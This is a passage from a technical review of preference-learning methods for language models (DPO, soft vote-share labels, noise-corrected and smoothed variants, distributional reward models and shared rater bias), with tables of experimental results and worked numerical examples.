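Cho and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B and Pythia 2.8B for one pass over the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with β = 0.1 for every method. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers to 805 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection with the same model's answers before preference training. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

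The table orders the methods by how hard they push the recorded winner's reward up, compared with DPO at the same gap. Soft cross-entropy uses the vote-based targets of VPO:

| Method | Push compared with DPO | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B, length-controlled | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | +0.75 | 26.6% | 18.1% | 49.9% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | +0.125 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 0 | 32.7% | 24.2% | 55.9% |
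| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | −0.1 | 35.0% | 25.0% | 51.6% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | −0.3 | 52.1% | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Soft cross-entropy | −(1 − p) | 55.4% | 49.6% | 57.1% |

DPO made LLaMA 7B much worse, so another method could beat DPO just by doing less damage. A constant smoothing rate of 0.3, which ignores the vote counts, closed 19 points of the 23-point gap between DPO and soft cross-entropy. After a correction for answer length, even the model trained with soft cross-entropy was no better than the model it started from. The LLaMA results are therefore good evidence that soft labels can prevent this damage, but they do little to show that vote counts improve a model.

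On Pythia, DPO did well, and soft cross-entropy led it by less than the standard error of 1.5 points. Chance differences between training runs may be larger than that error. When Cho and colleagues lowered the number of imaginary votes per side from 1 to 0.3, the win rate fell from 57.1% to 49.1%, even though this change hardly alters the targets. For a pair with scores of 14 and 9, the label moves from 0.600 to 0.606. They also chose the value of 1 using the same AlpacaFarm prompts as in the main comparison, which gives their method a slight advantage.

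These cDPO results can't be compared with the ones that Furuta and colleagues list under the same name, which are for soft cross-entropy.

### Film reviews with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, so every pair had a better answer. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained each model on 10,000 pairs.

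After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. rDPO did as well as DPO did on clean labels. The size of rDPO's lead over DPO depends on when training stops, since DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400.

These conditions are ideal for rDPO because the errors are random, equally likely on every pair, and occur at a known rate. They are close to the worst possible for cDPO. With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO learns on average that the better answer wins 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. If cDPO's smoothing rate is also 0.4, its target falls to 52% and the gap to 0.08.

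Smoothing did help when the same researchers trained a separate reward model and then used it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the noise-corrected loss. Many implementations of PPO rescale the training signal, so a small gap in reward between answers may still change the model substantially. Smoothing may therefore do worse in DPO because of the size of the gap rather than because it ranks the answers less accurately.

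They also tested the DPO versions on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, with no artificial flips. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers improved by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large, with smaller differences. However, they tuned the flip rate for rDPO and reused it as the smoothing rate for cDPO, instead of tuning that rate separately.

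### When going further pays

On the film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, the methods that push the model harder did better. On LLaMA 7B, the order was exactly reversed. On Pythia, DPO did best among the methods that ignore vote counts, and it pushes harder than some of them and less hard than others.

This fits the usual rise and fall in performance as a model moves away from the reference. GPT-2 Large on film reviews would still be on the rising part of the curve, and LLaMA 7B on the falling part. The results on household plans fit too, since DPO greatly improved the model and soft cross-entropy did not improve it as much. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of the three papers compares its methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model.

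The choice of labeller and judge may determine where the curve turns down. For the film reviews, the same sentiment model determined which answer was better and gave the final score. For the household plans, PaLM 2-L labelled the pairs, helped select the final checkpoint and judged the results. If PaLM 2-L has an unusual bias, a model that exaggerates it wins more comparisons without being penalised. Furuta and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L agreed with people on 81.3% of 861 pairs, but this doesn't show whether people would prefer DPO's plans to those of soft cross-entropy.

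With the Reddit data, by contrast, the site's readers supplied the preferences and GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to unrelated instructions. Cho and colleagues note that readers often upvote engaging comments that don't answer the question well. In one example, someone asks why the same water feels different on the head and the body. A short comment that tells the reader to google "human homunculus" has a score of 21, and a fuller explanation has 9. DPO treats the short comment as the certain winner, while VPO gives it a target probability of 0.69. Learning such preferences too thoroughly could easily make a model worse in GPT-4 Turbo's judgement.

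A mismatch between labeller and judge can't be the whole explanation, though. Pythia improved under DPO with the same votes and the same judge, and rDPO did well on Anthropic's human labels with GPT-4 as judge.

### β, decoding and length

Soft cross-entropy and DPO used the same β in both the household-plan and Reddit experiments. A smaller β for soft cross-entropy might have reversed the household-plan result, and a larger β for DPO might have reversed the LLaMA 7B result. Neither paper reports testing these changes, so the shared β is the most serious weakness of both comparisons.

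Greedy decoding may have made the difference larger on the household plans, because a moderate change in probabilities affects the output only if it changes which token is most likely. Sampling would also reflect improvements that leave the most likely token unchanged. Greedy decoding doesn't explain the film-review result, because rDPO stayed ahead of the other DPO variants at every temperature Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested.

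Plan length is another possible cause. For the goal "grab other dirty laundry", the printed example plans have three steps for soft cross-entropy, six for DPO and seven for GDPO. The judge's instructions called for complete and informative plans, which probably favors longer ones. A few examples are weak evidence, but the household-plan results are not corrected for length.

Controlling for answer length can change which method wins. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the answers, and DPO produced answers about twice as long as soft cross-entropy did. On AlpacaFarm, soft cross-entropy had the higher raw win rate, 56.9% to 53.9%, but DPO led 58.1% to 56.6% after the win rates were adjusted for length.

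### Random flips or real disagreement?

It is partly true that noise correction wins when labels contain random errors and soft labels win when people really disagree. For example, if 70% of people prefer one answer and nobody makes mistakes, rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.3 wrongly turns that preference into a certainty.

But random flips don't determine whether soft cross-entropy beats DPO. Furuta and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels for the household plans. Going from 10% to 30% lowered each method's win rate by about three points and left their order unchanged: GDPO fell from 84.3% to 81.1%, DPO from 83.0% to 79.6%, and soft cross-entropy from 73.4% to 70.6%.

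The difference between AI labels and human votes doesn't explain the conflict either, because AI labels don't always favor DPO. With UltraFeedback's AI scores as labels, soft cross-entropy beat DPO by 57.4% to 50.1%. The test prompts came from the training set, so the result may partly reflect memorisation.

### Newer comparisons

In the largest recent study, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), DPO beat constant smoothing in 18 of 21 comparisons. Cho, Ahn and Yun trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on seven sets of prompts, with a reward model as judge. Their own method uses the model's current reward gap to decide whether to follow a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie.

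Results for the other methods depended heavily on the data. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method labeled rDPO won an average of 55.5% of comparisons against DPO, second only to PLC-DPO at 60.5%. But rDPO averaged no more than 50.2% on UltraFeedback, so it must have averaged at least 58% elsewhere.

ROPO, a method from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), showed the opposite pattern. It reduces the influence of labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions and drops the pairs with the highest loss. Its win rate averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 46.7% over all 57 combinations, and was only 12.7% in one of them. Liang and colleagues had reported that flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by at most 4% in their own tests.

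Cho, Ahn and Yun also flipped labels at random, but their result is only weak evidence against noise correction. The win rate of their rDPO baseline fell from 49.4% with 5% of labels flipped to 26.9% with 30% flipped, which seems to contradict the film-review result. However, the opponent was a DPO model trained on clean labels, and the table doesn't include DPO trained on the flipped ones. It is also unclear which loss they tested, because their list of baselines credits rDPO to Park and colleagues, who are known for a length-regularised version of DPO that others abbreviate as R-DPO.

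These experiments don't use vote shares. The most relevant evidence from data with several human raters per pair comes from *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which compares reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

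| Dataset and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Vote shares gave better probabilities on PPE-P for both datasets, but neither kind of label was consistently more accurate on RewardBench.

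The researchers then used the MultiPref reward models to improve a small language model and judged the results with a larger reward model. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, vote shares and majority labels performed about equally well. Under PPO, the model trained with majority labels soon deteriorated, while the one trained with vote shares held up better. This fits the idea that majority labels mainly exaggerate the reward gaps between answers, because picking the best answer depends only on the ranking, whereas PPO weighs the size of the reward against the KL penalty. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented the deterioration.

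*RE-PO* (2025) trains language models directly on MultiPref and estimates how reliable each of its 227 annotators is. It reports better results than DPO with both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It compares the new method only with DPO, so it doesn't show what vote shares alone would achieve. Cho, Ahn and Yun found no overall advantage for the same method on data without several raters per pair, where it averaged 49.2% against DPO.

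Some of these datasets are also less suitable than they seem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair but discarded pairs whose three closest judgements differed by more than two grades. Halpern and colleagues left out tie votes when they used MultiPref. Both choices remove information about contested or evenly matched pairs, where the methods differ most.

### An experiment that could settle the question

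None of these comparisons settles the question, because none trains language models on the same human votes with each loss and compares the resulting models at equal KL divergence. Such an experiment could use MultiPref, including all individual votes and ties, to train models with DPO on majority labels, soft cross-entropy on vote shares, GDPO and rDPO.

Experiments need two controls. The first is constant smoothing at several rates. The second keeps the winner of each pair but gives it the vote share of a randomly chosen pair, so that soft cross-entropy trains on the same mixture of strong and weak labels without any information about which pairs people found difficult.

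Each method needs its own range of β values and at least three training runs per setting. The researchers should plot win rate against KL divergence for every model, using both greedy decoding and sampling. New raters from the same population as the original raters should compare the answers, and the researchers should analyze answers of similar length separately. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 53% from 50% requires about 2,200 independent comparisons between two models. The same raters could also vote on several hundred unseen pairs to show which method predicts vote shares best.

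Repeating the experiment after flipping 20% of the individual votes would test noise correction. If rDPO performed best only on the flipped data, this would support the view that it suits random errors but not real disagreement.

The comparison between real and shuffled vote shares matters most. If training on real shares produced better answers at the same KL divergence, information about individual pairs would be useful in practice. If shuffled shares produced equally good answers, soft labels would help only by limiting how far training moves the model, and a developer could get the same benefit from hard labels by choosing a better β or smoothing rate.

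## What does a vote share hide about a divided group?

A vote share does not show whether raters are indifferent or strongly divided. If half of them choose A, they may all have been undecided, or half may strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The logit of 0.5 is zero, so a single reward function gives the two answers equal rewards in both cases.

### Indifferent or split?

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much a vote share fails to determine about a group. It counts a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and describes each pair by three numbers. The average vote, μ, equals 2p − 1. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between raters of each rater's own average vote. α is the fraction of answers that would be "tie" or "can't say" if the form allowed them. When it doesn't, the paper assumes that raters who would have given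 those answers toss a coin.

Anonymous votes determine only μ. The other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

At a share of 0.7, for example, τ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.84. At a share of 0.5, three very different groups produce the same votes:

| Group | τ | α | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
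| Everyone is torn | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but must choose | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Asking the same raters again identifies the firm camps, because the difference between the last two columns is always τ/2. This formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their views, so raters who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are. A "no preference" button separates raters who see a tie from those who are torn.

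Estimating τ for every pair would take many votes. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous votes per pair in their simulations, plus up to 64 repeated votes and 64 votes with a tie option. Preference datasets usually have fewer than ten votes per pair, so a developer could realistically estimate τ only for whole categories of prompts.

### Two groups, one reward

A divided population causes a second problem. Even if every group follows the Bradley–Terry model, the population as a whole generally doesn't, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose half the raters give answers A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent between all three:

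| Pair | First half | Second half | All raters | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| A against C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Under Bradley–Terry, gaps add up. A share of 0.69 means a gap of 0.80, so two such gaps should put A 1.60 above C and give it 83% of the votes. A wins only 74%, and it could never win more than 75%, because the indifferent half always splits evenly. The last column shows the soft cross-entropy optimum when all pairs count equally, which is wrong for every pair and would not improve with more votes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls such a fit a projection, meaning that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true shares in KL divergence.

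The Bradley-Terry model can still hold when raters disagree, though. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the model can apply to a population in which each rater has a definite preference, as long as differences in their personal biases follow a logistic distribution. In a group split into two separate camps, they don't.

Recovering two groups from vote shares requires enough answers to the same prompt. With n answers, there are 2n − 1 unknowns (n − 1 reward gaps for each group and the size of one group) and n(n − 1)/2 shares. Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, which give one share for three unknowns. Five answers give ten shares for nine unknowns, and according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), that is enough for almost all parameter values if raters compare every pair.

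### What a single reward recovers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes that an answer wins against the others. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects the votes but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is voting.

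The result follows from the same rule that explained the cycle of 0.7 shares. At the optimum, each answer's predicted shares add up to its recorded total. If A has a higher reward than B, A's predicted share is higher against every opponent, so A's total is higher too. Ranking by reward is therefore the same as ranking by total. As before, this holds only if each answer has its own reward and all pairs have equal weight.

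The Borda count largely ignores how much each side cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant need the information badly. Suppose that 80% of users give the answer without the grant a reward 1 higher, and the other 20% give the answer with it a reward 8 higher. The answer with the grant gets 42% of the votes, and its learned reward is 0.34 lower than the other's, although its average reward across users is 0.8 higher.

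The two rankings agree if opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every answer, but they can disagree when some answers are more divisive than others. No algorithm can correct this disagreement in general using only anonymous comparisons, because populations with different average rewards can produce the same votes.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count favors mediocre answers. Three equally large groups judge summaries:

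| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, by a tiny margin. It wins 50.3% of the votes against each of the others, which gives a reward gap of 0.013. At β = 0.1, training on these shares raises the odds of a medium summary against a short one by only 14%, whereas maximising the average reward would multiply the odds of a short summary against a medium one by 28. So the soft labels barely favour medium summaries here, but they miss a large improvement. Majority labels from a very large panel would be worse, since they would record medium as the certain winner of both comparisons.

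The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer samples. In another of their examples, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, DPO ranks the second above the first, but at 4% it ranks the first above the second, even with unlimited data. The first answer does better against the third than the second does, so its Borda count rises relative to the second's when the third is sampled more often.

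To see how often this matters, they estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. A change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking of the options in 306 questions and the top option in 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. In the other four fifths of the questions, the ranking didn't depend on sampling.

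### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In the simplest version, each answer has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the result is 0.5 whatever the spreads are. A pair with an even split therefore says nothing about its own spread, which has to come from other comparisons. Suppose A and B both have a mean of 0, but A has a standard deviation of 3 and B one of 1. Against an answer C with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, B wins 92% of the votes and A only 74%. A divisive answer loses more often to bad ones. It would look the same if each rater were simply unsure about A, so the spread doesn't separate opposing camps from individual doubt.

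Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The text explained 89% of the variance in reward for a model trained only on the helpfulness half, and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness half. It explained 53% for a model trained on both halves without labels to tell them apart, and this drop revealed the mixture.

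They then used jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, and counted how often each reward model rated the harmful answer above a safe one. The categorical model predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels instead of a mean and a spread.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
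| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions of the reward models score each answer by the first percentile of its rewards, so an answer that some raters would hate gets a low score. Models that predicted a distribution did worse unless the scoring took the spread into account. The test covered only reward models, and no chatbot was trained on their scores.

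### Do reward models notice contested pairs?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures don't count pairs with only ties or slight preferences as disagreements. In samples examined by hand, the most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore not noise that a developer should want to remove.

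They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models and tested whether a small predicted gap between two responses indicated a contested pair. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model predicts a smaller gap for a random contested pair than for a random other pair, so 0.5 is chance level. Models trained on every individual vote scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, and models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48.

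A single reward that fitted every vote share would confuse contested pairs with ties, but it would still give them smaller reward gaps than clear wins. The model trained on individual votes did worse than this on new MultiPref pairs. It gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 67% when raters agreed and 58% when most of them called a tie, so it had learned something about which answers are equally good. But it treated pairs that divided raters much like pairs they agreed on.

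Distributional models did slightly better. A model that predicted a mean and a spread scored 0.62 and 0.58, and one that predicted the full distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Part of the gain came from richer labels, because these models also learned from ties and grades or from the ratings themselves. When a mean-and-spread model learned only from which answer won, it scored 0.55 and 0.57, and its accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell to 53% and 57%, about ten points below the others.

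### Fixing the scale with anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that vote shares alone can't identify both the means and the standard deviations, because different values can give the same preference probabilities. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor.

Its solution is to ask about answers one at a time. An anchor label records whether an answer's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, and two thresholds t₁ < t₂ are enough. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal quantiles of the probabilities that the answer exceeds each of them. Then

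s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

If an answer passes a threshold of −1 for 84% of people and a threshold of 1 for 50%, the corresponding standard normal quantiles are 1 and 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If the answer had passed the lower threshold for 98%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

Rescaling everything by a common factor only changes the units, not which answers are the most divisive. The ambiguity is more serious when every answer appears in only one pair, because each pair can then be rescaled separately, and only the network's generalisation across pairs relates the spreads in one pair to those in another. Anchors solve this problem too, if they come from many people.

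In the experiments, either a language model or another reward model, Skywork, gave each answer one score, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. A spread learned from such labels partly reflects how hard it is to predict Skywork's score, which isn't the same as human disagreement. The training data also left out every pair with a share of exactly 0.5.

The anchored models were more accurate. With HelpSteer3 and a 3-billion-parameter model, RewardBench accuracy was 79.4% for a single reward trained on vote shares, 78.7% with a spread but no anchors, and 82.7% with Skywork anchors. Skywork scores 93.1% on the same benchmark, so the gain may come from copying a stronger reward model rather than from modeling disagreement better.

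### Several reward functions

Another option is to train several complete reward functions, each representing a consistent point of view, instead of giving each answer a spread of scores. Halpern and colleagues call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, for example, three of five equally weighted functions should rank A higher. The method needs vote shares but not a record of who cast each vote.

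They prove that a small set of reward functions is enough. For a mean squared error of ε between the two shares, the number of functions grows only as 1/ε, however many raters or prompts there are. As in an opinion poll, one can pick k raters at random and use their reward functions. The expected squared error is then at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions can keep the typical error to ten percentage points. But even for a single prompt with exactly known shares, no efficient algorithm finds a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP.

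In practice they add one function at a time, training each on the error left by the previous ones and then readjusting all the weights. On four datasets, two to four functions predicted held-out vote shares better than any single reward function could. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison treats a single reward function's prediction as all-or-nothing. For a pair of answers with a vote share of 0.7, such a prediction has a squared error of at least 0.09, while the usual Bradley–Terry model could predict 0.7 exactly. A stronger argument for using several functions is that they differ, since on MultiPref some pairs of functions ranked new answers in partly opposite orders.

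Pairwise calibration doesn't distinguish an indifferent group from a split one. It assumes that every rater has a definite preference, so at a share of 0.5 half of the functions must prefer A even if every rater is indifferent. It also doesn't identify the camps in a split group. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population, while it is the favorite of a third of people in the second. A set of functions can therefore match all the pairwise vote shares and still describe the wrong population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one would have to ask raters to rank or choose among more than two answers to tell such populations apart.

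### The case for one reward

A deployed model often has to give one answer without information about which group a user belongs to. Shirali and colleagues argue that it should then maximise the average reward over all groups, because votes determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. Adding five points to all of one group's rewards never changes how answers rank by average reward, but it can change which group is worst off, and therefore which answer is best under a rule that protects the worst-off group.

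If two camps are the same size and have equally strong but opposite preferences, the average gap is zero, which is also what soft cross-entropy learns from a share of 0.5. DPO then leaves the odds between A and B as they were in the reference model. If those odds were even and the developer samples from the model, both camps get their preferred answer equally often. Under greedy decoding, the same camp would get its preferred answer every time.

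When the Borda count and the average reward differ, the average isn't obviously better. Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose, and someone can be consistent about something trivial. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count gives these preferences less weight, but it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

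The harm from ignoring the groups can be modest. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's dialogues with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A single reward model trained on anonymous votes ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. Taking one vote from each group and keeping only unanimous results raised this to 93.9%, and raised agreement for DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. If each group follows Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that a unanimous vote is for A rather than B equal the sum of the groups' reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of groups. The method requires knowing each rater's group, and it discards every contested vote. They prove that with more than three groups, any direct loss guaranteed to find the right policy must also discard every contested vote.

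*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far a method's average utility can fall below the best achievable in the worst case. For standard training on a single reward, the shortfall can be unlimited if the compared pairs aren't independent draws from one distribution. Nash learning, which looks for a model whose answers win at least half the votes against any other model's, has the best possible worst-case guarantee, even though it produces a single model.

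Whether a compromise is acceptable also depends on the subject. A medium-length summary may suit people who wanted a short or a long one, but there may be no middle ground between answering a question and refusing to. If repeated votes show two groups with firm, opposing preferences, a developer can have the model ask what the user wants or present both views. If the voters are indifferent, either answer will do, and collecting more votes on the pair would waste money.

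## What happens when raters lean the same way?

When raters lean the same way, their vote share converges to the wrong value. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of that value but doesn't correct it. A soft label trains the model to match the biased share, so the reward gap stays finite but includes the raters' full bias.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose that people who judged only the content of two answers would split evenly. One answer is longer, and 53% of the people in the rater pool choose it for that reason. The developer wants to learn p = 0.50, but the pool's true share is q = 0.53. Votes from m independent raters estimate q without bias, as Li and colleagues prove, so the expected squared error relative to p is

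(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/m

The number of votes appears only in the second term:

| Votes | Typical random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.03 | 0.161 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.030 |

The bias becomes the larger part of the error at about 280 votes per pair. Nobody collects that many votes on one pair, but a network pools evidence across pairs. If raters favour longer responses across 100,000 pairs with one vote each, the network can learn that bias very accurately, even though each label is noisy.

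Held-out votes don't reveal a bias that the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that test votes from the same raters contain the same bias. A model that has learned the bias will even predict those votes better than one that has not.

A shared bias is different from correlated errors, although the two often occur together. Correlated votes carry less information than independent ones, as in the Reddit example. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of any size is no more precise than ten independent raters. Correlation alone doesn't push errors in a fixed direction, so its effects would cancel over many separate projects. But a developer usually has one dataset, where an error that pushes all the raters the same way has the same effect as a bias.

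Errors are strongly correlated among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 sentence pairs and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more such judges could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Used as soft labels, these two figures imply reward gaps of 2.3 and 9.2. The judges also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" too often, which accounted for about half of the cases in which all nine were wrong.

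*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with preference pairs. Ten votes from small open models carried as much information as about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of up to 0.97 for such panels, and at that level ten votes carry barely more information than one.

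### How a bias becomes a reward

One can write a shared bias as a tilt on some feature f of the answers, such as their length, how far they agree with the user, or how confident they sound:

logit(q) = logit(p) + t · (f(A) − f(B))

Here t is the amount raters add to the log-odds for each unit of the feature. Soft cross-entropy is lowest at z = logit(q), so a well-fitted reward gap z includes the full bias. If the unbiased preferences follow a Bradley–Terry reward r(y), the fitted reward is r(y) + t · f(y). This is also a valid Bradley–Terry reward, so the model can fit the biased votes perfectly, and the bias doesn't show up as poor fit.

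In the example above, the shift from 0.50 to 0.53 adds log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, to the reward gap. The trained model's odds of producing the longer answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/β), which is 3.3 at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 0.05. If the reference model produced both answers equally often, the model trained with β = 0.1 produces the longer one 77% of the time. A genuine preference of 53% would have had the same effect, because it would have produced the same label.

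The effect on the output depends on the reference model. If it gives the favored answer 1% of the time, a factor of 3.3 raises this to about 3%. The tilt can also accumulate. If raters add 0.12 for every 100 extra words and the model learns a reward that is linear in length, an answer 300 words longer gains 0.36. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by 37, even if no rater saw two answers so different in length.

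Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same shift from 0.50 to 0.53, but they add the bias to the probability instead of the log-odds. This makes almost no difference near an even split. For a pair with a true share of 0.95, however, adding 0.12 to the log-odds gives 0.955, while adding three percentage points gives 0.98, which raises the reward gap by 0.95 instead of 0.12. We can't tell from votes on close pairs which description is right, so it is risky to estimate a bias from them and extrapolate it to lopsided pairs.

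### Are majority labels safer?

If a bias moves a pair's share from 0.48 to 0.55, the majority label from a very large panel changes from 0 to 1, and the best reward gap goes from minus infinity to plus infinity. The soft label rises by only 0.07 and its best gap by 0.28. This error is smaller, but at β = 0.1 it still multiplies the policy's odds of producing the favored response over the other by about 17.

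The difference is just as clear for a whole class of pairs. Suppose the data contain many pairs of equally good answers, and 53% of raters choose the longer one in each. The model learns one gap for length:

| Label | Learned share for the longer answer | Reward gap | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, any number of votes | 0.53 | 0.12 | × 3.3 |
| Majority of 10 votes | 0.57 | 0.30 | × 19 |
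| Majority of 100 votes | 0.73 | 0.97 | more than × 16,000 |

Collecting more votes per pair therefore makes the bias worse if the developer keeps only the winner, but leaves it unchanged if the developer trains on vote shares.

A bias that doesn't change the winner doesn't change the majority label. If a bias moves a share from 0.70 to 0.77, a large panel's majority label is 1 either way, while the best gap for the soft label rises from 0.85 to 1.21. A small bias therefore causes small errors in soft labels on every pair it affects, whereas it causes errors in majority labels only on close pairs, where those errors are very large. Soft labels limit the damage when many pairs are close, the bias is small, and β is not too low. They don't help when the bias is large compared with the real differences between answers.

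Cheng and colleagues' argument for majority votes doesn't apply when raters lean the same way. It addresses cases where the assumed curve relating reward gaps to votes is wrong, but a shared lean changes the rewards themselves and leaves that curve unchanged.

Smoothing doesn't separate the bias from the signal either. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 turns a share of 0.53 into 0.524 and lowers the gap from 0.12 to 0.096, and it shrinks a genuine 53% preference just as much. Strong preferences lose more than half of their gap, as in the earlier 99% example, while the bias loses only a fifth and so becomes larger relative to them. Doubling β halves the influence of both the bias and the signal. Robust DPO increases the bias because it treats the raters' near-indifference as a sign of random mistakes. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, it raises the gap from 0.12 to 0.15.

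### The same pair, judged by a different pool

A share can be misleading even when every rater judges carefully and honestly. Suppose 90% of one group prefers A, and 20% of another group does. The pool's share depends on how many raters come from each:

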